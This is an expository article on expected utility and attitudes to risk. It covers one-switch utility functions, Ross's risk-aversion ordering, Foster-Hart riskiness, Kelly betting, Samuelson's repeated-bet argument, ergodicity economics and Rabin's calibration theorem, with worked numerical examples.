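Two of Bell's families have absolute risk aversion that rises with wealth, which Bell and Li both regard as unrealistic. A sum of two exponentials can have falling absolute risk aversion, but if both exponentials are cautious it falls only as far as the smaller of the two coefficients, so some gambles with a positive mean stay unacceptable at every wealth. As Li recounts, Bell also required that an extremely rich person be close to risk neutral. That leaves

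u(w) = w − b·e^(−cw), with b and c positive.

Under this function, the person ranks gambles by

m − b·e^(−cw)·r,

where m is the mean outcome and r is the average of e^(−cx) over the outcomes x. The term r measures risk, and b·e^(−cw) acts as a price on it, which falls as the person gets richer. If X has both the higher mean and the higher r, the break-even wealth is

w = (1/c)·ln[b(r_X − r_Y)/(m_X − m_Y)].

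Li applies a function of this kind, 0.0003w − 8.48e^(−w/2775), to gambles A and B. A person with this utility prefers B when poor and switches once, at a wealth of about $4,436, to A, which has the higher mean.

In *Strong One-Switch Utility* (2001), Bell and Peter Fishburn describe this separation of mean and risk as one of the function's attractions. They also present a stronger condition that only the linear-plus-exponential family satisfies. Li explains that when a person switches gambles as they get richer, the newly preferred gamble should have the higher mean. A sum of two exponentials can violate this condition. With coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.0005 and suitable weights, a person switches from X to Y as wealth rises and never switches back, although X has the higher mean. Bell and Fishburn also worked out which functions satisfy Bell's original condition in three theories that relax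 expected utility, including one in which people weight probabilities.

Satchell and Pedersen (2001) classified a large set of utility functions by how the preferences they imply switch as wealth grows, and related the results to falling absolute risk aversion. Sung and Wincelberg credit them and Bell with the result that a smooth, concave utility function with falling absolute risk aversion allows at most one flip if and only if it is a sum of two exponentials. This includes linear plus exponential as the limit in which one coefficient is zero. *Multiattribute One-Switch Utility* (Tsetlin and Winkler, 2012) extends the condition to choices with several attributes and shows that a sum of two exponentials can approximate every function that satisfies it.

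Pedersen and Satchell, in *Risk, Utility and Switching between Gambles*, point out that these results concern gambles with fixed money stakes, whereas the return on an investment multiplies the amount invested. For such investments, a choice made under a single CRRA function never flips as the amount invested grows. Sung and Wincelberg report that, given falling absolute risk aversion, the utility functions that allow at most one flip are mixtures of two CRRA functions.

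Sung and Wincelberg also find that a researcher who estimates the weights in a mixture of two CARA functions does not need to estimate wealth separately. Giving less weight to the more cautious function affects choices exactly as adding wealth does. With coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.0005, for example, cutting the weight on the more cautious function from one half to one quarter is equivalent to adding about $2,747.

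### When one gamble is plainly riskier

X and Y differ in several ways, but the choice can flip twice even when one option is just a riskier version of the other. Suppose a person with log utility holds a ticket with a 50% chance of winning nothing. If the ticket wins, a coin toss decides whether it pays $6,000 or $14,000. The organiser will replace the toss with a guaranteed $10,000 for a fee, which the person owes whether or not the ticket wins.

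The person would pay at most about $63 to remove the extra risk at a wealth of $1,000, $137 at $5,000, $135 at $10,000 and $35 at $100,000. If the fee is $100, they keep the risk at $1,000, pay to remove it at $5,000 and $10,000, and keep it again at $100,000. At $1,000, the fee itself puts them off, because they would have to pay it even after winning nothing, when each dollar matters most to them. The second toss matters only after they have won at least $6,000.

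Pratt's result covers only the price of removing all risk, which falls with wealth. *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large* (Ross, 1981) argues that the Arrow-Pratt measures are too weak for comparing two risky options and proposes a stronger ordering. A utility function v is more risk averse than u in the Arrow-Pratt sense if v''/u'' is at least v'/u' at each level of wealth. Ross requires a single number λ such that v''(x)/u''(x) ≥ λ ≥ v'(x)/u'(x) for every x. The person with v will then pay at least as much as the person with u for any reduction in risk that keeps the mean the same, even if some risk remains. In *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2023), the Arrow-Pratt ordering corresponds to a greater willingness to insure fully, and Ross's to a greater willingness to insure partly, for instance with a deductible.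 The ordering can also compare one person at two levels of wealth, where v is their utility when poorer and u their utility when richer. Under log utility, Ross's condition then holds for the ticket only above a wealth of roughly $14,000, its largest prize. Linear-plus-exponential utility satisfies it everywhere, because adding wealth multiplies u'' by the same factor at every point. *When Ross meets Bell* (Denuit, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger, 2011) shows that it is the only function that also satisfies, at all wealth levels, a matching condition on prudence, −u'''/u''.

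### Do several flips count against a utility function?

As Sung and Wincelberg describe Bell's argument, a person whose risk aversion falls with wealth may start to prefer the riskier of two gambles once they are rich enough. At still higher wealth they tolerate risk even better, so they should have no reason to switch back.

This argument assumes that the options differ along a single scale from safe to risky. X and Y do not, because X has the larger spread but Y's worst outcome is worse. The ticket is a harder case for log utility, since keeping the second toss is clearly the riskier choice. Even there, the poor person has an understandable reason to refuse the fee. Whether the double flip is a fault depends on whether someone who tolerates more risk overall should also be more tolerant of every added risk. Ross's ordering requires this, but the Arrow-Pratt measures do not.

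A rival principle allows utility functions under which a choice can flip many times. Tsetlin and Winkler, in *Multiattribute Utility Satisfying a Preference for Combining Good with Bad* (2009), consider a person who would rather combine good lotteries with bad ones than good with good and bad with bad. In the simplest case, this person prefers a certain $10 to an even chance of $20 or nothing. If the person also prefers more money to less, their utility must be a mixture of exponentials, which can contain more than two. Most commonly used utility functions are mixtures of this kind, including log utility, as the integral above shows.

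Giving up log and CRRA utility also has a drawback when stakes grow with wealth. Under Li's linear-plus-exponential function, a person with $100,000 accepts an even chance to gain 91% of their wealth or lose 90% of it, because the gamble adds $500 to their expected wealth and the exponential term subtracts only about $385. A person with log utility would need a possible gain of at least 900% to accept the same risk of losing 90%. At a wealth of $2,500, Li's function favours gamble B, which has a one-in-ten chance of leaving the person with $500, while log utility favours A.

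The second flip may also be too small to matter much in practice. At a wealth of $5,000, the person with log utility values Y only about $20 more than X, and each gamble is worth roughly $5,000, so a little randomness in their choices would hide the preference. Bell's preferred functions may have a similar problem. Scholz has examined whether the single switch that a sum of two exponentials allows is large enough for a person to notice.

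## Repeated gambles and long-run growth

Bernoulli derived the logarithm from an assumption about how much people value extra money. The same break-even wealth can be derived without a utility function for a person who faces many gambles in a row and wants either only to avoid going broke or to make their wealth grow as fast as possible.

### Avoiding bankruptcy

In *An Operational Measure of Riskiness* (2009), Foster and Hart imagine a person who is offered a series of gambles and can take or refuse each one. The person cannot borrow and does not know which gambles will come. Each gamble has a positive expected value and a possible loss, and is a larger or smaller version of a gamble on a finite list. The person sets a critical wealth for each gamble, which doubles when the stakes double, and refuses the gamble when they own less than that. Bankruptcy means that wealth shrinks towards zero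 over time.

Foster and Hart prove that every gamble has a number R that acts as a floor. If the person's critical wealth is at least R for every gamble, they avoid bankruptcy with probability one, whatever sequence comes. If it is below R for even one gamble, some sequence bankrupts them. The number solves

E[ln(1 + x/R)] = 0,

where x stands for the gamble's outcomes. (Foster and Hart call the gamble g and write R(g), but here g remains the CRRA coefficient.) The equation states that the average of ln(R + x) equals ln R, so R is the break-even wealth under log utility.

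For an even chance to win $120 or lose $100, R is $600. At that wealth, a win multiplies wealth by 6/5 and a loss multiplies it by 5/6, so one of each leaves the person where they started. At a wealth of $200, the factors are 1.6 and 0.5, so one of each leaves 80% of the original amount. If later gambles stay in the same proportion to wealth, a person who keeps accepting them loses about 10.6% of their wealth per round in the long run.

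The proof uses the logarithm of wealth. A person who refuses every gamble whose R exceeds their current wealth never takes one that lowers log wealth on average, so their log wealth cannot drift down without limit. If a person accepts a gamble when their wealth is below its R, a long run of suitably scaled copies of that gamble makes their log wealth drift steadily down.

Repeating a bet can be dangerous even when the stakes stay the same. A person with $600 who accepts the same $120 bet for as long as they can cover a loss has a roughly 40% chance of eventually being unable to cover one. Under Foster and Hart's rule, if the first bet lost and left the person with $500, they would refuse to repeat it and wait for a smaller one.

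For some gambles, no wealth level solves the equation. For example, if every amount between a $100 loss and a $200 gain is equally likely, the average change in log wealth is positive even for a person who owns only $100. The critical wealth is then the largest possible loss.

R is the minimum wealth at which accepting a gamble is safe, so a more cautious person is safe too. People with CRRA utility and g of at least 1 satisfy the rule because their break-even wealth is never below R. A person with square-root utility accepts the $120 bet at any wealth above $302.50 and so can go bankrupt. The guarantee covers even the worst possible sequence of gambles, so R may be stricter than necessary for someone who knows roughly what offers to expect.

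### Choosing the size of a bet

In 1956, John Kelly published a rule for choosing how much to stake on repeated bets. It maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies wealth. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* explains that in horse racing, maximising expected wealth instead leads the gambler to put everything on one horse and lose it all if that horse loses.

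For a double-or-nothing bet with probability p of winning, the best stake is 2p − 1 of current wealth, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* sets out. If a win pays b dollars for each dollar staked, the fraction becomes

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

*A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* gives the example of a fair coin that pays two dollars for each dollar staked, for which the optimal stake is therefore 25% of wealth. For a bet with an even chance to win $110 or lose $100, b = 1.1 and the optimal fraction f is 1/22 of wealth. At that fraction, wealth grows by about 0.11% per toss in the long run and doubles in roughly 610 tosses.

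A person with log utility accepts this bet as a take-it-or-leave-it offer if their wealth is above $1,100. If they can choose the stake, they stake $100 only when their wealth is $2,200.

| Initial wealth | Fixed offer: win $110 or lose $100 | Preferred stake at the same odds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Refuses | $45.45 |
| $1,100 | Indifferent | $50.00 |
| $1,500 | Accepts | $68.18 |
| $2,200 | Accepts | $100.00 |
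| $5,000 | Accepts | $227.27 |

A Kelly bettor with $2,200 would choose to stake $100 on a 50:50 bet that wins $110 or loses $100. At $1,500 the bettor would prefer a smaller stake, but staking $100 is still better than not betting. At $1,100 the stake is twice the Kelly fraction, and the extra risk cancels the whole benefit. The bettor therefore refuses a fixed $100 stake only below $1,100, although people sometimes put the cutoff at $2,200 because they confuse accepting a bet with choosing its size. The wealth at which a stake is ideal is exactly twice the cutoff for any bet with equal chances of winning and losing, and close to twice for many others. For a 60:40 bet to win or lose $100, the cutoff is $256.81 and the stake is ideal at $500.

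### One bet refused, a hundred wanted

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a bet he had offered some colleagues at lunch. Each could call a coin toss and win $200 if right or lose $100 if wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but said he would take 100 such bets.

The average gain from the hundred bets is $5,000, and the colleague has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money, which happens if he wins 33 tosses or fewer. Samuelson nevertheless thought the colleague had misused the law of large numbers. Adding bets makes a loss less likely, but it also raises the largest possible loss, here to $10,000. Someone who maximises expected utility has to weigh every outcome, including that loss.

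Under Samuelson's theorem, a person who would refuse a single bet at every wealth level within some range must also refuse any sequence of these bets that keeps them within the range. Suppose each bet is a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. The person would refuse the second bet whether they won or lost the first, so two bets are worse for them than one, which is already worse than none. The same reasoning extends from 100 bets back to none, but only if the person would refuse the bet at every wealth level they might have before a toss. Before the hundredth toss, that ranges from $9,900 below the starting point to $19,800 above it. Matthew Rabin later showed that a similar premise implies absurd refusals of much larger bets.

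People with CARA utility and a coefficient above 0.0048 meet the condition of Samuelson's proof, because they refuse the $200 bet at every wealth level. Stephen Ross showed in 1999 that only linear and exponential utility lead a person to refuse the same gambles at all wealth levels. A person with log utility refuses the bet when their wealth is below $200 and accepts it when their wealth is above $200, so the proof does not apply. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long sequence might be worth taking if single tosses became acceptable at higher incomes and losses at lower incomes were not infinitely painful.

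Some utility functions do produce the colleague's choices. Whelan cites examples by Tversky and Bar-Hillel and by Nielsen in which the utility curve has a kink at one level of wealth. Suppose a person is at such a kink, and each dollar below it matters 2.5 times as much as each dollar above it. One bet offers an even chance of +200 or −250 in utility, so they refuse. Two bets offer a one-in-four chance of +400, an even chance of +100 and a one-in-four chance of −500, which averages +25, so they accept. The inductive proof fails because the person refuses a single bet only close to the kink, and so wants the second bet whether they win or lose the first.

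Ross found general conditions under which a person who refuses a single favourable bet will accept a long enough series of such bets. As Whelan summarises them, the conditions limit how much utility a person can lose from bad outcomes and require the utility of winning to rise without bound.

### Why log utility does not rescue the colleague

Whelan's 2024 theorem concerns people with decreasing absolute risk aversion, such as those with log or CRRA utility. For small gambles, the wealth at which such a person accepts N bets together rises with N. Let μ be the average outcome of one bet and σ² its variance. Replacing the utility curve with a parabola, as before, the person is indifferent to N bets when their absolute risk aversion equals

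2μ/(σ² + Nμ²).

A person must be richer to accept more bets. For large gambles, Whelan calculated exact wealth thresholds under CRRA utility. With a relative risk aversion of g = 2, a person needs $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $435 for two, $475 for three and $1,103 for eleven. Under log utility, the break-even wealth rises from $200 for one bet to about $248 for two, so a person with $220 accepts one bet but refuses two.

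A person with enough wealth to accept N bets may still prefer fewer. With g = 1.5 and wealth of $1,719, a person accepts twelve of the $110 bets but would prefer six.

An exact proof for log and CRRA utility treats them as blends of CARA functions. For a CARA function with coefficient s, let φ be the average of e^(−sx) over the outcomes of one bet. Because the bets are independent, the average for N of them is φᴺ. One bet changes expected utility in proportion to 1 − φ, and N bets change it in proportion to 1 − φᴺ, which is never more than N(1 − φ). Summed over the blend, the change from N bets is at most N times the change from one bet, so if one bet lowers expected utility, N bets do too. Samuelson's conclusion therefore holds for log utility even though his premise does not.

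The colleague's wealth doesn't explain the two answers. Whelan finds that a person with $10,001, just enough to cover 100 losses, refuses the hundred bets if the CRRA coefficient g is above 8.5, but refuses a single bet only if g is above 48. No CRRA coefficient therefore fits both refusing one bet and accepting a hundred. Whelan thinks the most likely explanation is loss aversion, or giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and that the odd choice was refusing the single bet.

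The answer changes if the person can stop partway. Whelan cites a 1996 result by Christian Gollier that people with decreasing absolute risk aversion will start a sequence at a lower wealth when more optional rounds remain. For example, a person with log utility and $190 refuses a single even-odds bet to win $200 or lose $100, but accepts if they can choose whether to bet again after seeing the first result. After a win they have $390 and bet again, and after a loss they stop. The break-even wealth is about $181 with this option, compared with $200 for a single bet and $248 for two bets with no option to stop. Samuelson's colleague did not have this option because Samuelson held him to all 100 tosses.

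Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1. This spreads the original risk over many tosses instead of adding more risk. The average gain is still $50 and the largest loss is still $100, but outcomes near the average are much more likely. A person with log utility and $190 refuses the single bet of $200 against $100 but accepts this package.

### Growth as a replacement for utility

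Foster and Hart's rule permits many attitudes to risk. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) make the stronger claim that a reasonable person should maximise the growth of wealth over time and needs no utility function to do so.

Their argument turns on ergodicity. In their usage, a quantity is ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average over a long time converges to that value. Wealth itself is not ergodic, so its expected value can be a poor guide to what happens to one person. The right quantity depends on how gambles repeat:

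- If each round adds or subtracts a fixed random amount, the change in wealth is ergodic. Maximising growth then means maximising expected wealth, as if utility were linear.
- If each round multiplies wealth by a random factor, the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. Maximising growth then gives the same choices as log utility.

In one example, a fair coin toss either raises wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together leave 90% of the original amount, so in the long run wealth falls by about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, a person who began with $1,000 has an expected wealth of about $131,500 and a median wealth of about $5. The chance of finishing ahead is about 14%, and the average is high because of a few very large gains.

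*The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) attributes Bernoulli's logarithm to the multiplicative process by which wealth changes, not to the pleasure of money. The preferred choice can therefore reverse as wealth changes without any appeal to taste. At $1,000, the $110 bet is a gain of 11% or a loss of 10%, and repeating it at those percentages shrinks wealth in the long run. At $1,200, the same dollar amounts are smaller percentages of wealth, and repeating the bet at those makes wealth grow.

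This explanation works only if the stakes grow in proportion to wealth. If the bet stays at $110 against $100, wealth changes additively and Peters and Gell-Mann's criterion favours the bet at every level of wealth, leaving aside the risk of running out of money. They regard additive repetition as unrealistic because it gives a millionaire and a penniless person the same chance of gaining $10,000. They also concede that their methods offer little help with a gamble that has nothing after it.

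### Testing the idea in Copenhagen

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people choose differently between gambles when outcomes multiply their wealth instead of adding to it. Each of 18 participants came on two days and started each day with 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155. On one day, images on a screen added or subtracted fixed sums of up to 428 kroner. On the other, they multiplied the balance by factors ranging from about a half to about two. After learning the effect of each image, participants made 312 choices between gambles, each with even odds of landing on one of two images. The computer then applied ten randomly selected outcomes to the balance, and the participants kept the money.

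Choices fitted roughly linear utility on the additive day and roughly logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day. Maximising growth predicts this shift, but a fixed utility function does not. However, the experiment was small, and the log utility applied to the balance in the game, whereas Bernoulli's w is a person's total wealth. Someone with substantial savings and log utility over total wealth would be close to risk neutral on both days.

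Doctor, Wakker and Wang criticised a preliminary version of the study in 2020. They argued that because participants received only a final payment, a test of expected utility should examine the distribution of final payments, not each choice separately. The experimenters also replaced sequences that would have ended outside a range of 0 to about 4,000 kroner, so the process was not purely additive or multiplicative. Multiplying is harder than adding, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds, which could produce greater risk aversion on the multiplicative day without any change in the utility function.

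A later study, *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024), simulated evolution in multiplicative gambles to look for the best level of risk aversion. It leaves open how much caution comes from other sources, such as the possibility of "death" in the gamble, and whether some of it is a bias. It points out that the long-run return on one asset matters less when a person holds many unrelated gambles at once.

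### Replies to the growth argument

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) gave the main theoretical reply to Peters in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*. They argue that expected utility ranks probability distributions, including those of one-time choices. It assumes nothing about averages over time and does not require a person to ever receive the average utility, whereas Peters's theory needs ergodicity.

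They also give an example in which maximizing growth is a bad goal. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under process A, each round multiplies wealth by 0.001, which leaves less than a cent at the end. Under process B, each round multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise divides it by a one followed by 200,000 zeros. B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the person with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the logarithm of the disaster's multiplier is so negative that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of it outweighs the likely gains. Almost everyone would choose B. A person with log utility would choose A for the same reason, so the example also counts against log utility at extreme losses. Expected utility theory, though, allows other utility functions.

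Doctor and colleagues add that people spend money throughout their lives, want to avoid a bad year, and may need more while raising children. A single growth rate doesn't capture these concerns. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (2023) argues that Peters never defines the economic problem he is trying to solve and that his approach yields few testable implications.

Samuelson had objected to growth maximisation long before this debate, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971). He accepted that the Kelly bettor will, with a probability approaching one, end up ahead of someone who consistently bets a different share, but a higher probability of being ahead does not necessarily mean higher expected utility. His 1963 paper shows that choosing whichever option is more likely to come out ahead can lead to circular preferences. Suppose option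 X is slightly more likely to bring a small gain than a large loss, Y changes nothing, and Z is slightly more likely to bring a small loss than a large gain. X probably beats Y, and Y probably beats Z, but Z beats X about three times in four.

A long horizon also does not make the Kelly share optimal for CRRA investors with g other than 1. If a person stakes the same share of wealth in each of N independent rounds of a bet, final wealth is initial wealth multiplied by N random factors. Expected utility is then proportional to the product of N identical terms, so the best share for one round is also the best for a thousand. For the $110 bet at g = 2, that share is about 1/44 of wealth, or half the Kelly share.

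Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts Samuelson's points as correct but defends Kelly betting as useful in practice. He and Hausch simulated a series of 700 bets, starting with $1,000 and with an average profit of 14% of the stake on each bet. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with Kelly stakes and with half-Kelly stakes.

| Result over 1,000 runs | Kelly | Half Kelly |
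|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Runs that finished at $1,000 or less | 130 | 46 |
| Runs that finished above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Even after 700 favourable bets, the unluckiest Kelly bettor had lost 98% of their starting money. Someone who cares mostly about the median might still choose Kelly stakes, while a person with g = 2 would choose roughly the stakes in the half-Kelly column.

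## What follows if a small gamble is refused at every level of wealth

Samuelson's argument about his colleague assumes a person who refuses the same bet at every level of wealth within some range. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that a person who maximises expected utility, never seeks risk, and refuses a bet over a few dollars at every wealth level must also refuse bets that almost anyone would take.

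### From a $10 loss to a $100 loss

An even chance to win $11 or lose $10 gains 50 cents on average. A person who refuses it at wealth w has

u(w + 11) − u(w) ≥ 0, but no more than u(w) − u(w − 10).

The next $11 therefore add no more utility than the last $10 did. Per dollar, they are worth on average at most 10/11 as much. For a risk-averse person, the slope of the utility curve, u', never rises with wealth. The slope at w + 11 is then no more than the average slope just above w, and the slope at w − 10 is no less than the average slope just below it, so

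u'(w + 11) ≤ (10/11)·u'(w − 10).

The slope of the utility function falls by at least one eleventh across those $21. If the person would also refuse the bet at w + 21, it falls by at least another eleventh across the next $21, and so on. A dollar $210 further up therefore adds at most 39% as much utility, and a dollar $2,100 further up adds less than 0.01% as much.

Steps of $11 give a tighter limit. Let r be the utility of the last $10 the person owns. The next $11 are worth at most r. At w + 11 the person refuses again, so the second $11 are worth at most as much as the $10 just below them. Those $10 are worth at most 10/11 of the first $11, so the second $11 are worth at most 10r/11, the third (10/11)²r, and so on. The series adds up to 11r, so no prize, however large, can add more than 11r.

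Collins (2019) reworked the proof in *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* and corrected several errors in its printed formulas. He explains that Rabin used $11 steps in 2000 and $21 steps in a 2001 article with Richard Thaler, so the 2001 article gives a slower rate of decline.

Losses grow more painful in the same way. The last $10 are worth r, and the $10 below them at least r. At w − 20 the person also refuses the bet, so the third $10 down are worth at least as much as the $11 above them, which are worth at least 1.1r. The fourth $10 are worth at least as much as the third. Continuing down in pairs, a loss of $100 costs at least

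2(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641)r = 12.21r.

This is more than 11r. The person therefore refuses an even chance of losing $100 whatever the prize on the other side.

The theorem holds without a specific formula for u, but CARA utility gives a quick check. A person with c of about 0.0091 is indifferent to the $11 bet at every level of wealth, and would refuse any 50–50 bet with a possible loss above about $76, however large the prize.

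The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson published an earlier version of this argument in 1988. Suppose that at every level of wealth a person is indifferent between a sure $7 and an even chance of $21 or nothing. The second and third $7 must together be worth as much as the first, the third and fourth as much as the second, and so on. Every $7 can have a positive value only if each is worth about 0.618 of the one before. All possible gains, including the first $7, are then worth about 2.618 times the first $7, so the person prefers a sure $7 to any lottery with less than a 38% chance of winning, however large the prize. Rabin proved a general theorem and gave numerical estimates for many bets.

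### Refusal over a limited range

A person who refuses an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 at every wealth level also refuses any even bet with a possible loss of $1,000, however large the possible gain. Because refusal at every wealth level is a strong condition, Rabin also considered a person who refuses the $110 bet only at wealth levels below $300,000. At $290,000, this person refuses an even chance to win $718,190 or lose $1,000, and an even chance to win $12 million or lose $2,000.

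The value of an extra dollar falls sharply between $290,000 and $300,000. After the 90 steps of $110 in that range, it is at most 0.02% of what it was at $290,000. Even if the utility curve is a straight line above $300,000, each extra dollar there is worth almost nothing to the person. Collins points out that the position of the range hardly matters. A person with $1,000 who would refuse the $110 bet at every wealth level up to $11,000 also turns down the chance to win $718,190.

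In *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, Safra and Segal (2006) worked out how the result depends on the refused bet and the length of the wealth range. In the table, a person refuses an even chance to lose $100 or win the amount in the first column, at every wealth level from their current one up to $20,000 or $40,000 above it. The other columns give the loss at which the person must also refuse an even chance to lose that amount or win $10 million.

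| Gain in the refused bet | Refusal over the next $20,000 | Refusal over the next $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $101 | $3,720,787 | $1,392,440 |
| $105 | $89,752 | $5,035 |
| $110 | $3,450 | $2,310 |
| $125 | $1,125 | $1,125 |

Refusing a nearly fair bet implies little, since many people would decline to risk $3.7 million for a $10 million prize. But a person who refuses the $110 bet over a $20,000 range of wealth would not pay even four cents for a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 million, a ticket worth $100 on average. If the refusal holds over a $30,000 range, the person also turns down a gamble that pays $1 million 1,699 times out of 1,700 and otherwise loses $30,000.

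### A choice that never flips

Rabin's premise is that a person refuses the same small gamble at every wealth level in a range. Log utility satisfies this premise only at very low wealth. For an even chance to win $11 or lose $10, the break-even wealth is 11 × 10/(11 − 10), or $110, so a person with log utility refuses the bet below $110 and accepts it above. The same person refuses very favourable bets only when a loss would bring them close to ruin. In Collins's example, someone with less than about $100,000 turns down an even chance to win $1 million or lose $90,900.

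Log utility avoids the absurd conclusion, but it cannot explain why ordinary people refuse small bets. A person with log utility and $10,000 would take the $11 bet, because it is worth as much to them as a certain gain of 49 cents.

A person with CRRA utility and $10,000 in wealth needs a g of about 91 to refuse the $11 bet. At that value, they also refuse any 50-50 bet in which they could lose more than about $77, whatever the prize. Under CRRA utility, a single refusal is enough to produce Rabin's conclusion, because g fixes the whole utility curve.

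Without a formula for the utility curve, one refusal at one wealth level proves much less. The refusal could come from a kink in the curve at exactly that wealth, like the one that reconciles the answers of Samuelson's colleague. Rabin rules this out by assuming that the person also refuses the gamble at neighbouring wealth levels.

Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, observes that a person with decreasing absolute risk aversion who refuses a bet at one level of wealth also refuses it at every lower level. Such a person's refusal of the $110 bet at a wealth of $300,000 would therefore imply refusal across the whole range in Rabin's example.

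### Is the premise realistic?

In *Loss aversion etc*, the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that the conclusion depends on what he calls "translation invariance", the assumption that the same attitude holds over a wide range of wealth. In a similar example from his 1998 article on teaching, a person is indifferent, at every wealth x, between a sure x + $10 and a gamble with a 55% chance of x + $20 and a 45% chance of x. Each additional $10 is then worth 9/11 as much to the person as the previous $10, so the person prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $1 billion or nothing.

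Collins goes further and argues that the absurd results come from assuming that people refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Collins considers this unrealistic because most evidence suggests that absolute risk aversion falls as people get richer. The economists Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano similarly argue that if relative risk aversion is moderate, absolute risk aversion must shrink towards zero as wealth grows, so people accept the small bet once they are rich enough.

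This objection is good against refusal at every wealth level but weaker against refusal over a $20,000 range of wealth, which is why Safra and Segal shortened the range. Under log utility, absolute risk aversion falls by only about 4% between $500,000 and $520,000, so someone who refuses a bet at $500,000 for reasons other than a kink in utility there has little reason to accept it at $520,000. Wakker's observation also counts against the critics' appeal to decreasing absolute risk aversion, because they have to maintain that moderately wealthy people accept such bets, not only very wealthy people.

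Some evidence favours Rabin. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, cite a survey of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million. Of these clients, 71% turned down a hypothetical even chance to win $550 or lose $500. A person with log utility accepts that bet at any wealth above $5,500. A person with CRRA utility and $10 million would refuse it only if g were at least about 1,800.

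The statistician Radford Neal, replying to Gelman, suggested that a small loss can do more harm than its face value. Someone who loses $10 may have no cash for lunch and need a detour to the bank, which takes time worth more than a dollar to them. Counting that inconvenience makes the bet unfavourable, so refusing it at every wealth level implies nothing strange. This may explain some refusals of small cash bets, but it hardly explains why people with millions would turn down a $50 advantage in a hypothetical bet.

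### Beliefs about the odds

Rabin's theorem takes the odds as given. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, lets people have their own beliefs about the chance of winning and lets the utility of money depend on which event occurs. Refusing the $11 bet across a range of wealth then commits a person only to refusing bets that risk at least as much and offer no better ratio of gain to loss.

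For example, a risk-neutral person who thinks the chance of winning is 45% expects to lose 55 cents on the $11 bet. This person refuses it at every level of wealth, but accepts a bet at the same odds to win $1,000 or lose $100. For bets with stated odds, such as those in a laboratory, Whitmeyer asks why people should base their choices on the odds the experimenter announces.

This explanation works best when someone else chooses which side of the bet the person gets. Samuelson let his colleague call the coin. A person who thinks heads has only a 45% chance should call tails, which then has a 55% chance. If someone refuses the $11 bet on both heads and tails at every level of wealth, the two refusals together imply that the slope of utility in each case falls to at most (10/11)² of its value with every $42 of wealth. This is the same average rate as in Rabin's argument, so Whitmeyer's explanation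 does not let a person who refuses both sides avoid Rabin's conclusion.

### Utility of income

Rubinstein, in *Comments on the Risk and Time Preferences in Economics*, and Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, object to a different step. Nothing in the axioms of expected utility requires outcomes to be amounts of final wealth. They could be changes in wealth, which Cox and Sadiraj call income. Refusing the $11 bet at every wealth level then means only that

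u(11) − u(0) ≤ u(0) − u(−10).

This is a single fact about one curve, so repeating it at other wealth levels adds no information. The curve's slope does not have to shrink step by step.

Cox and Sadiraj give an example in which an income of y dollars has utility y^0.9 if y is at least 1, and 0.9y + 0.1 otherwise. A person with this utility needs an even chance of gaining about $149 to risk losing $100, and so refuses the $110 bet at every level of wealth. But the same person accepts an even chance to win $3,412 or lose $1,680. Cox and Sadiraj show that if utility instead depends on final wealth, a person who refuses the $110 bet at every level of wealth above $100 also refuses any even bet with a possible loss of $1,680 or more, however large the gain.

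The drawback is that wealth no longer affects the choice, so a pauper and a billionaire with this utility function always choose the same gamble. Cox and Sadiraj therefore also propose utility functions with two separate inputs, initial wealth and income. In their worked example, however, wealth enters only through e^(−w), which is practically zero for anyone who owns more than about $10. The required gain is therefore still about $149 at any realistic wealth. To describe people who take more risks as they get richer, one would need a different function of the same general kind.

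Rubinstein, whose version has separate preferences for each level of wealth, does not think that Rabin's result refutes expected utility. He illustrates this with a similar paradox about time. Adam is so impatient that whenever he has no apple today, he will give up two of tomorrow's apples to get one now. If this holds throughout a single fixed ranking of apple schedules, he prefers two apples today to two apples a day for life starting on day 18.

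This is because each extra day of delay doubles the supply he will give up. He gives up two days' supply with a delay of one day, and 131,072 days' supply, or about 359 years, with a delay of 17 days. Rubinstein concludes that economists should choose carefully what they count as an outcome rather than abandon the theory whenever a set of assumptions produces a paradox.

### Wakker's answer

Wakker replies that utility of income is another name for reference dependence, in which people judge outcomes relative to a reference point. This idea is central to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose.

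Rabin's argument does not apply to utility of income, because the starting point moves whenever wealth changes. If the starting point stayed fixed, u(x) would only be shorthand for the utility of final wealth, w + x, and the argument would apply in full.

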